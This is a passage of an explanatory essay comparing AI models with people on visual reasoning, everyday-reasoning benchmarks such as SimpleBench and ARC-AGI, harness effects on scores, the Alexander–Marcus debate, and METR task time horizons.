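Suppose a photo of a clock is 640 pixels wide. It has 1,600 patches, and if the software merges them in groups of four, the language model gets 400 vectors, each covering a square 32 pixels wide. If the minute hand is 300 pixels long, its tip moves about 31 pixels per minute, or roughly one square. But if the software first shrinks the photo to 160 pixels wide, the tip moves less than 8 pixels per minute. The model can then read the exact minute only if the vectors record where the hand lies within each square. The vectors may lack this detail because developers often train encoders to match pictures with captions, and a caption like "a clock on a wall" doesn't include the angle of the hands.

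Even when the image vectors contain the necessary detail, the language model may not use it well. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems given as text and as pictures of the same text, and all the models did worse with the pictures. The paper suggests that training may teach a model what the image vectors mean without teaching it to reason from them as it would from the same problem in words.

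When a task ends in an action, the model can also get the action itself wrong. Suppose a model has to look at a photo of a wall clock and set a phone alarm for 40 minutes later. It could misread the minute hand, read the clock correctly but add the minutes wrongly, or work out the right time but tap the wrong button. In each case the user gets a wrong alarm and can't tell from the alarm alone whether the model failed at seeing, reasoning or acting.

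### The same words as text and as a picture

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separated seeing from reasoning by giving seven models the same questions as ordinary text and as images of black text on a white background. In another test, they first asked the model only to copy out the text in the image, then gave it that copy as a new question. Here are the percentages of school mathematics problems that four of the models got right.

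| Model | Text | Image | Image, copied out first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B could clearly read the images, because it did as well from its own copies of their text as from the original text. But when given images, it mostly answered without working through the problem. Across the tests, its answers averaged 32 characters for images and 618 for text.

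Sun and colleagues then trained the model on its own written solutions to the text versions, paired with images of the same problems. They changed only the language model, not the vision encoder. The score on images rose from 30.7 to 92.7 percent. This is strong evidence that the main problem was what the model did after reading the image. It is another case of a model failing to use an ability it has.

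GPT-5.2's results on the copying test are harder to interpret, because it did very well when working directly from images but much worse when working from its own copies. Copying can introduce errors, so a low score after copying doesn't prove that a model can't read the image.

On three other sets of exam questions, GPT-5.2 lost only about one or two percentage points when it got images instead of text. The difference was much bigger for questions about Wikipedia articles, where it scored 97.5 percent with text and 71.7 percent with screenshots. On questions about scientific papers, however, it scored higher with images of the pages (77.3 percent) than with text (51.9 percent). Changing the font also moved some models' accuracy by up to 47 points, and a font that imitates handwriting lowered accuracy the most.

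A strong model can do almost equally well with clean printed text whether it is given as text or as an image, and a weaker one may do worse with images because of a habit that further training can fix. These results therefore don't support the claim that models in general reason badly about anything in an image.

### Pictures in place of words

Seeing involves more than reading printed words. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in 1,516 exam questions with AI-generated pictures of the things those words name, such as playing cards or a gas tank. The picture versions had an average of 4.6 pictures each, and the study tested 42 models on both these and the original questions.

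All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. The table shows some of the newer models.

| Model | Words only (%) | With pictures (%) | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 92.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 | 91.4 | 6.2 |
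| GPT-5.2 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1 | 83.3 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.4 | 75.9 | 19.5 |

(The drops come from unrounded scores.)

The pictures also make the input longer, which could cause mistakes. To test this, Hua and colleagues gave nine of the models the original words plus blank white pictures, and scores changed by at most one point. They also replaced each word with a picture of the printed word. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.6 percent on this version, so most of its drop came from difficulty recognising what the ordinary pictures showed. The same was true of six other models. Telling models to think step by step raised scores on both versions but didn't reliably narrow the gap, which also suggests that the models struggle more with recognising the pictures than with reasoning.

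However, some of the pictures may be unclear. Two people who chose what each picture showed from four options were right 92.0 and 89.2 percent of the time. At those rates, if mistakes are independent, a person would misread at least one picture in about 32 to 41 percent of questions averaging 4.6 pictures. Many of those mistakes wouldn't change the answer, but people would probably lose some points too. Nobody tested people on the full questions, so we can't say how much of the models' drop is a gap to humans.

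The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers selected the questions. One condition was that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the question correctly in words. When they used GPT-5-mini instead, the drop grew from 5.7 to 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.2 to 7.7 for Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of the nine models they retested stayed the same, so it is more reliable than the exact numbers.

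An experiment supports the idea that text-heavy training contributes to the problem. Hua and colleagues gave an older Alibaba model, Qwen2-VL-7B, extra training on text alone, and its gap between words and pictures grew from 23.2 to 26.8 points. When they instead used the same training examples with some words replaced by pictures, the gap was 16.7 points. So developers can reduce this kind of mistake, though a sizeable gap remained in this experiment.

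### Clocks, tangled lines and blocks

Tests like these work only for problems that can be described in words. You can replace a picture of a playing card with the word "card", but it's very hard to describe a tangle of lines well enough for someone to follow one of them. When a task depends on a picture like that, it's best to compare the model with people who see the same picture.

ClockBench, created by Alek Safar, tests whether models can read analogue clocks, do calculations with the time, move the hands by a given angle and convert between time zones. At its launch in 2025, people read the clocks correctly 89.1 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 8.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

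Scores have risen a lot since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI progress, gives 50.1 percent for the top model and 90.1 percent for people. But some of the rise may come from changes in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 percent at launch and 18.9 percent on a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

In two cases on that leaderboard, the version of a model that reasons more scored lower. The ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4 percent, while the version that reasons at length scored 14.4 percent. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 percent, while GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high scored 11.1 percent. The versions differ in more than how long they reason, so this doesn't prove that reasoning lowers scores. But if the models identified the clock hands correctly and only made mistakes in working out the time, you would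 expect more reasoning to help.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of visual skills. Its task types come from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and it leaves out pictures that require much reading or cultural knowledge. Its 388 questions cover 22 types of task, including mazes, matching shapes and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1 percent right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 percent. GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2 percent.

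In one question, lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core through a tangle to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the route of the cup's line in words but switched to another line at a crossing. It swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Every model struggled to count stacked blocks. The best model was right 20.5 percent of the time, while the adults were always right.

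Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school, and 20 questions is a small sample, so these comparisons are rough.

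The claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly" goes too far. Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, so it can't have scored much above 80 percent. The three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini, so they must have got at least about a fifth of the questions wrong. The comparison with adults is much stronger, because the adults answered all 388 questions and did far better than any model.

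Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words and then reason about the words. A phrase like "curves down to the left" describes many lines, so the model loses track of which one it was following. The transcript about the bins is consistent with this explanation, although a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

A second test suggests that having to answer in words is only part of the problem. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions so that image-generating models could draw their answers, for example by tracing a path through a maze. The best of these models got 18.3 percent right, and all three models tested got every maze wrong. The scores aren't directly comparable with those for written answers, because the models are different and drawing a path precisely is a separate skill, but letting a model draw its answers is clearly not enough to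 solve the problem.

GPT-5.2 scores 88.7 percent on exam questions with pictures but 34.4 percent on BabyVision, probably because the two tests require different information from a picture. A model can recognise a gas tank from a rough idea of what is there, but to follow a line or count blocks it needs exact positions. The image vectors may not preserve those positions, or the language model may not use them properly.

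### Acting on a screen

To use a computer, a model typically gets a screenshot and chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. A *harness*, the software around the model, carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. The model has to read the screen, decide what to do and find the right place to click, many times in a row. If it clicks the wrong button and doesn't detect the mistake, it may carry on as if the step had worked.

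OSWorld tests models on real computer tasks across several operating systems. Stanford HAI reports that the best accuracy rose from roughly 12 percent to 66.3 percent, within six points of human performance. The gap is far smaller than on clocks, even though using a computer requires acting as well as seeing and reasoning. Screens are probably easier to see accurately because they contain a lot of clean text and standard buttons. Developers can also often use a program to check whether a task succeeded, so they can train models on many such tasks.

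OSWorld 2.0, a newer version, has two kinds of score that are easy to confuse. At launch, the full-completion rate was 20.6 percent. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but that score includes credit for partly completed tasks.

A model's partial score can be much higher than its full-completion score. If every task has ten parts and a model always does seven of them, its partial score is 70 percent and its full-completion score is zero. So the increase from 20.6 to 72.6 percent doesn't measure progress between the launch and GPT-6 Astra. Someone who asks a model to book a train ticket gets little benefit if it picks the right train and fills in the passenger's name but never pays.

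Models do much worse when they have to act in a home. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed in only 12 percent of real household tasks, compared with 89.4 percent on RLBench, which tests robot arms in simulation. Objects and their positions are much less predictable in a real home. The robot's hardware can also fail, so the 12 percent doesn't measure the language model alone.

### A person tries the puzzle in text

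If the form of the input can hurt a model's performance this much, it may hurt people's performance too. One reader of Sotala's list tried his sliding puzzle under conditions more like a model's, writing only text, without drawing pictures or copying and pasting earlier grids.

The reader tried to move Star up into a square that Leaf occupied, forgot that they had already moved Star, typed out a grid with pieces in the wrong places, and confused the current arrangement with the target. After a lot of backtracking, they found a correct 15-move solution and were 80 percent confident in it. They said these were familiar mistakes that anyone could make, but that a person would normally erase them without mentioning them.

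Another reader objected that the test was still too easy. On a screen, the rows of the grid appear one above the other, so a person can see which pieces are neighbours. A model gets a single sequence with symbols that mark the ends of the rows. The first reader agreed and added that they had also gained an unfair advantage by correcting typing errors, including some wrong labels.

Which comparison is fair depends on what you want to find out. To test whether models are worse than people at keeping track of moving pieces, you should give both the same awkward format and forbid the same aids. But if you want to know whom to ask for help with a puzzle, both should be free to work in their usual way. A person could push coins around on a table, and a model could write a program, as OpenAI's o3 did to solve the puzzle.

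The text-only attempt is good evidence that slips like the models' don't require an inhuman way of thinking. But the reader noticed the slips and fixed them before giving an answer, whereas all five models in Sotala's test gave answers with illegal moves. The models may differ from people more in checking their work than in making mistakes. One patient volunteer can't settle this, since other people might have given up or submitted an illegal solution. Testing a larger group of people, all working in text alone, would show how often their final answers break the rules.

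### What the explanation leaves out

People combine text and images when they ask for help. They send a photo of a timetable and ask when they should leave, or a screenshot of an error message and ask what to click. If the model misreads the timetable, the user misses the train whether the vision encoder or the language model was at fault. The mistake counts towards the error rate either way, and if most people would have read the timetable correctly, it is part of the gap to humans.

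Knowing the cause still helps, because different causes have different remedies. If a model can read a page but doesn't reason properly about it, the user can ask it to copy out the text and then ask the question in a separate message. The result for GPT-5.2 shows that this can also make the answers worse. Copying doesn't help when the model can't tell where a clock's minute hand points. The user then has to read the clock themselves, and developers have to improve the model's vision.

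The explanation also doesn't cover most mistakes on text-only questions, such as the car wash question. The models that recommended walking gave the distance as a reason, so they had clearly processed it. Both the models and the human raters took CORE-100 entirely in text, so a difference in modality can't explain why most of the models did worse than the raters.

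## Whether the gap is closing

CORE-100 measured the gap only once, in July 2026, so it can't show whether the gap is closing. That requires scores from several generations of models on a test that is easy for people and hard for models. SimpleBench, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come closest. On each, the best models started far below people and have since roughly matched or overtaken the average person, but it's surprisingly hard to say how well the average person does.

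### The vegetables on the plate

Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, created SimpleBench. He gives a sample question in Freethink's *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. In it, Stephen places a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate. He turns the plate upside down several times to look for marks on the other side, then counts the vegetables that remain on top, leaving out any fruit. The answer is zero, because everything has fallen off.

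In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered "one" or "two". Philip thinks the mention of fruit steered them toward the question of whether a tomato is a vegetable, which doesn't affect the answer.

The full test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with some trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 17 percent. Philip keeps nearly all the questions private so that models can't memorise the answers.

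On SimpleBench, the gap between the best model and the human baseline of 83.7 percent shrank from about 57 percentage points in 2024 to about two by June 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27 percent in 2024, the best result at the time, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, then reached 41.7 percent. By June 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 79.6 percent and Claude Fable had overtaken it with 81.9 percent.

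The baseline comes from only nine people. If each answered 25 random questions, as Tabbit's *SimpleBench everyday reasoning human baseline* reports, it rests on 225 answers and has a margin of error of about five points either way, or more if some people are much better at these questions than others. Philip had earlier reported an average of 92 percent from a handful of people who took the whole test, though he described them as more motivated and curious than average. That score is much further from the baseline than Claude Fable's is.

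Tabbit also reports that the leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent, which would put it above the baseline. The higher score needs confirmation, because according to SimpleBench's own introduction, Claude Fable is still the best model and people outperform every model. Even if the score is right, it is within the baseline's margin of error and below the earlier 92 percent. The best models seem to do about as well as people on SimpleBench, but there isn't good evidence that they do better.

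The standard instructions also help the models. They say to think step by step and to always pick "the most realistic answer", which strongly hints that the obvious answer may be wrong. People rarely include such a hint when they ask a chatbot for everyday advice, so the models may fall for these traps more often in ordinary use than they do on the test.

### What 100 percent means on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles released in 2025 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC tests. The puzzles are harder than the original ARC puzzles for both people and models. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists the human panel's score as 100 percent, which could give the impression that a typical person solves every puzzle.

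*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and that the final set includes only puzzles that at least two people solved. The panel therefore scores 100 percent by definition. If ten people tried every puzzle and exactly two solved each one, the panel would still score 100 percent, but the average person would score 20 percent.

The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates the real average human score from ARC Prize's charts. On the 120 puzzles behind the models' leaderboard scores, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, or 48 to 53 percent. ARC Prize's website gives 60 percent for the average person, but doesn't make clear which puzzles this covers.

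GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 52.9 percent, roughly matching the average test-taker. Gemini Deep Think later scored 85 percent, well above either estimate. No model has matched the panel. GPT-6.2 came closest, with 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The forum post had wrongly predicted that no model would ever score above 95 percent.

It isn't clear that any one person has matched the panel either. According to the post, nobody is known to have scored 100 percent on these puzzles. It would be fairer to compare the panel of people with a panel of ten models that gets credit for every puzzle at least two of them solve.

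The human average of about 50 percent probably understates what people can do if they try. ARC Prize paid participants $5 for each puzzle they solved in a 90-minute session, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles and looking for easy ones. Some puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer, according to the post, in which case even a perfect solver would need luck to get them right.

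The rule of two solvers also lets in some puzzles that very few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least two will solve it and it will count as solvable by humans. A model that fails such a puzzle hasn't made an obvious mistake. ARC-AGI-2 is therefore better evidence about how well models learn new rules than about whether they make obvious mistakes.

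### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to work them out by trying things. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public played the games in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game they saw.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, out of about ten who tried it. ARC Prize published all 342 plays of the 25 public games, and people finished 145 of them, or 42 percent. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 people finished one of the hardest.

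A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it takes on each level, compared with the median for people who completed that level, and not on the share of games it finishes. A model that completes every level in no more actions than that median scores 100 percent. Each median excludes people who got stuck on that level, so the average person scores well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at 48 percent on the public games.

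When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 percent, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The best scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5 percent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

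These scores aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that new instructions explicitly invited models to carry notes forward, and that ARC Prize wouldn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. But the new instructions were in place before the rise from 1.5 to 62.7 percent, so they can't explain the rise.

All of these scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same hidden games.

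The harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work the model can see. A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before each action. The Standard harness deletes this reasoning after the action and keeps only a record of moves and any notes the model wrote. OpenAI found that this harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. OpenAI had already tried these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra also suggest that the settings help. The adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

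TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous gain for two months.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because every company's model gets the same simple interface. It also thinks that a truly general AI should be able to manage under those conditions. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. It's also closer to what users get, since ChatGPT keeps the model's reasoning in this way.

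With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Even its score of 62.7 percent on the Standard harness is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, but that estimate is for the public games, which may be easier than the hidden ones.

By November 2026, the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97 percent in ARC Prize's list. The list doesn't show which harness was used, but GPT-6's 99.95 percent matches the Provider Adapter result. Smaller models are still far behind. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82 percent in October.

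The gap on these games closed in about six months, at least for the most expensive models. But ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence. A model can be excellent at working out how an unfamiliar game works and still make an obvious mistake, such as telling someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

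### Alexander, Marcus and a bet on lipstick

Sceptics have long objected that developers fix the mistakes critics publish but not the underlying weakness. Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus have debated this since 2022.

Alexander saw a repeating cycle in which Marcus would publish mistakes that supposedly showed a lack of real intelligence, a bigger model would stop making them, and Marcus would publish new ones. To support this, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He reported on Astral Codex Ten that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly you mark the answers.

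In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that language models had become more likely to get any given example right, and that GPT-4 might make fewer "absolute howlers" per attempt. But he thought GPT-4 would still lack a model of how the world works, and he offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis could find lots of failures within a day of getting access to it.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined to bet against Marcus because he also expected to see lots of failures from GPT-4. The two largely agreed about what GPT-4 would do, but disagreed about what its mistakes would mean.

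Alexander argues that GPT-3's failures don't show that a bigger model would fail too. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion and reasoned noticeably better. The human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, though he calls this estimate irresponsible. If ability keeps growing with size, you would expect a system a thousand times smaller than the brain to reason badly.

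He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. Five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so silly answers can come from a weaker version of the same ability and don't prove that the ability is missing. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-3 had the same kind of ability as the child, though, since the two could have reached similar scores in different ways.

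Alexander did make a $100 bet about image generation with a reader called Vitor. In 2022, image generators were bad at *compositionality*, meaning combining the parts of a scene as the prompt describes. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would require an internal model of the world and be about as hard as AI itself.

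They agreed on five prompts, including the fox, a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. The best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one picture was correct in every detail for at least three of the prompts. If they disagreed about the result, Gwern Branwen would judge.

The best generator at the time of the bet got none of the five right. Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory, saying that Google's Imagen had got three right. Readers protested, and professional graders from the data-labelling company Surge AI judged only one correct, so he withdrew the claim. In January 2024, Surge AI gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the final date and that Branwen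 agreed Alexander had won.

The terms were lenient, because one good picture in ten was enough. A generator that gets a prompt right only 10 percent of the time would still have about a 65 percent chance of passing it (1 − 0.9^10). But ChatGPT 4o produced its winning pictures on the first try, so it did much better than the terms required.

Alexander then tried a harder prompt, for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. ChatGPT 4o didn't get everything right. He thinks this is like a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, although he admits that the model has access to the prompt the whole time.

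Marcus conceded that Alexander had won, but not that the problem was solved. He argued in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that generative AI can memorise anything and that developers can produce extra training data for any known problem. He asked ChatGPT 4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

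Marcus is right that success on five published prompts doesn't establish a general ability. But he also reports that ChatGPT 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That scene is about as complicated as the five prompts but wasn't one of them, so memorisation of those prompts probably doesn't explain the result. The model seems to have improved at scenes of that complexity while still failing at more crowded ones.

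The bet also doesn't show whether size alone removes such mistakes, because developers changed much more than size between 2022 and 2025. The same is true of the ARC puzzles, where ARC Prize (2025) credits progress to reasoning models, which it considers as important an invention as language models, and to methods that repeatedly refine an answer. So Marcus could be right that making the 2022 models bigger wouldn't have been enough, even if Vitor was wrong about how hard the problem was.

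More recent evidence counts against Marcus's claim that these models don't build any model of the world. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, what rules they followed and which actions it planned. Its notes look very much like a model of a small world, and they helped it win. They don't show whether it does anything similar when someone asks about a car wash.

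In 2022 Alexander also gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He suggested that it might, for example, beat a ten-year-old. The best models now match adults on SimpleBench, so they may already be able to do that. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both recommended walking in Opper's undated car wash poll, so it is less clear that they make "few or no embarrassing errors".

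### Old examples, fresh examples and new kinds of failure

People arguing about whether the gap is closing can easily be talking about different mistakes. In one forum exchange about silly mistakes, a participant who was talking about old ones argued that lists of published examples soon go out of date. The other was talking about mistakes that nobody had listed yet. They were happy to believe that a new model could handle their own example, writing a text with an exact number of words, but they expected models to become superhuman at group theory while remaining only moderately good at ordering pizza.

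The claim that developers are fixing the mistakes could mean that models now solve the old examples, that they solve new examples of the same type, or that new types of failure are becoming rarer. The evidence for each is very different.

Plenty of evidence, such as Alexander's reruns and the pictures in his bet, shows that models solve old examples. But as with Sotala's list, we learn little from this success when developers may have trained on the examples. Many models still failed the car wash question months after it went viral, which is unusually long.

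There is also good evidence that models have improved on fresh examples of at least a few types of mistake. The best models improved greatly on SimpleBench, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, whose scored items aren't public, so developers can't have achieved this just by correcting a handful of mistakes that went viral.

Hidden questions don't rule out every kind of special training, though. Testers send the questions to the developers' computers whenever they run a commercial model, and developers can write thousands of similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. Practice on similar puzzles would make a model better at that type of puzzle, but it might not help with anything else.

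Another fix was much narrower. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 played ARC-AGI-3 with a hand-made harness and scored 97.1 percent on a game that the harness suited, but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained much of the solution. By contrast, the Provider Adapter only preserves the model's own working, and GPT-6 Astra scored its 99.9 percent on hidden games.

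Nobody has good data on whether new types of failure are becoming rarer. The ARC tests show that designers could still find them in early 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, models had already overtaken the average person on ARC-AGI-2, but they all scored below 1 percent on the new test. The best models have since passed both tests, but other gaps remain. For example, Stanford HAI still reports that people lead by 40 points at reading clocks.

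Many weaker models also show that success on one type of problem may not carry over to another. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small model scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average test-taker, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that difference may come from the harness. Even so, anyone who saw only its ARC-AGI-2 score would have badly overestimated how well it handles new games.

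New gaps may be closing faster than they used to. Models took about nine months to match the average person on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months to pass the estimated average on ARC-AGI-3. These are only two cases, and we can't infer how many other gaps there are from how quickly a gap closes. We can't infer it from low starting scores either, because benchmark designers pick tasks that models fail.

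A private set of everyday tasks could measure whether the gap is closing, but only if researchers chose the types of task before trying any of them on a model. They could ask a hundred people with different jobs to each describe a type of task that most adults find easy. By repeating this every year with new contributors, they could track the share of types on which models do clearly worse than people, and see whether new types of failure are becoming rarer.

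Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 could be a test that takes less work, if he says in advance how long a search can take and still count as easy, and also reports his unsuccessful attempts.

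## Consistency over repeated runs and longer tasks

SimpleBench and most other tests report averages, but the same average can mean different things for users. A model that scores 80 percent may always get the same four-fifths of the questions right and always fail the rest, which users can learn to avoid. Or it may get every question right four times out of five, so any answer could be wrong. Telling these cases apart requires running each prompt many times and measuring its *consistency*, the share of runs that give the right answer.

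### Small errors over many steps

A model can also become more accurate without its users seeing fewer failures, because people give better models longer jobs. Suppose a job has 50 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The model gets the whole job right 0.99^50 of the time, or about 61 percent. A newer model that makes half as many errors succeeds at the same job about 78 percent of the time. But if its user gives it jobs with 100 steps, it succeeds 0.995^100 of the time, which is again about 61 percent.

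Noticing and correcting errors makes a long task much more likely to succeed. If the first model repairs 80 percent of its wrong steps, only 0.2 percent of steps stay wrong, and it finishes the 50-step job 90 percent of the time. Suppose a person gets 3 percent of the steps wrong, three times the model's rate, but repairs 95 percent of those mistakes. That person finishes the job 93 percent of the time.

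Checking can also introduce errors. If the model that repairs 80 percent of its errors also spoils 0.5 percent of its correct steps, its success rate drops from 90 to 71 percent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that models told to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones. In experiments it describes, earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that didn't reason before answering, while Alibaba's Qwen3 stayed fairly stable over 100 turns with reasoning switched on. Real steps therefore aren't independent, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide.

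### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

The best-known measurements of longer tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. METR timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, almost all about software. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds, and one of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its success rate:

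success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the model's 50 percent *time horizon*. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Both horizons are measured by how long a person would take, and the model usually finishes much faster.

In the original study, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones. A model that could do half of the one-hour tasks therefore reached 80 percent success only on tasks of 10 to 15 minutes, and 80 percent is a fairly weak standard of reliability.

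A model with a 50 percent success rate may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

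### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an *agent*, meaning a model with software that lets it take actions, has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

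success rate = 0.5^(t / T50)

T50 is the 50 percent horizon. To find the 80 percent horizon, you set the success rate to 0.8 and solve for t:

t / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about one-seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data.

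Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's formula much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that it had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite, the highest at the time, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. The formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes.

The two numbers are weak evidence for the obvious interpretation that Opus 4.5 can do impressively long tasks but slips surprisingly often on short ones, although that interpretation may be partly true. In January, METR (2026) stressed that the 95 percent confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also warned that the 80 percent figure isn't an independent measurement, because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve.

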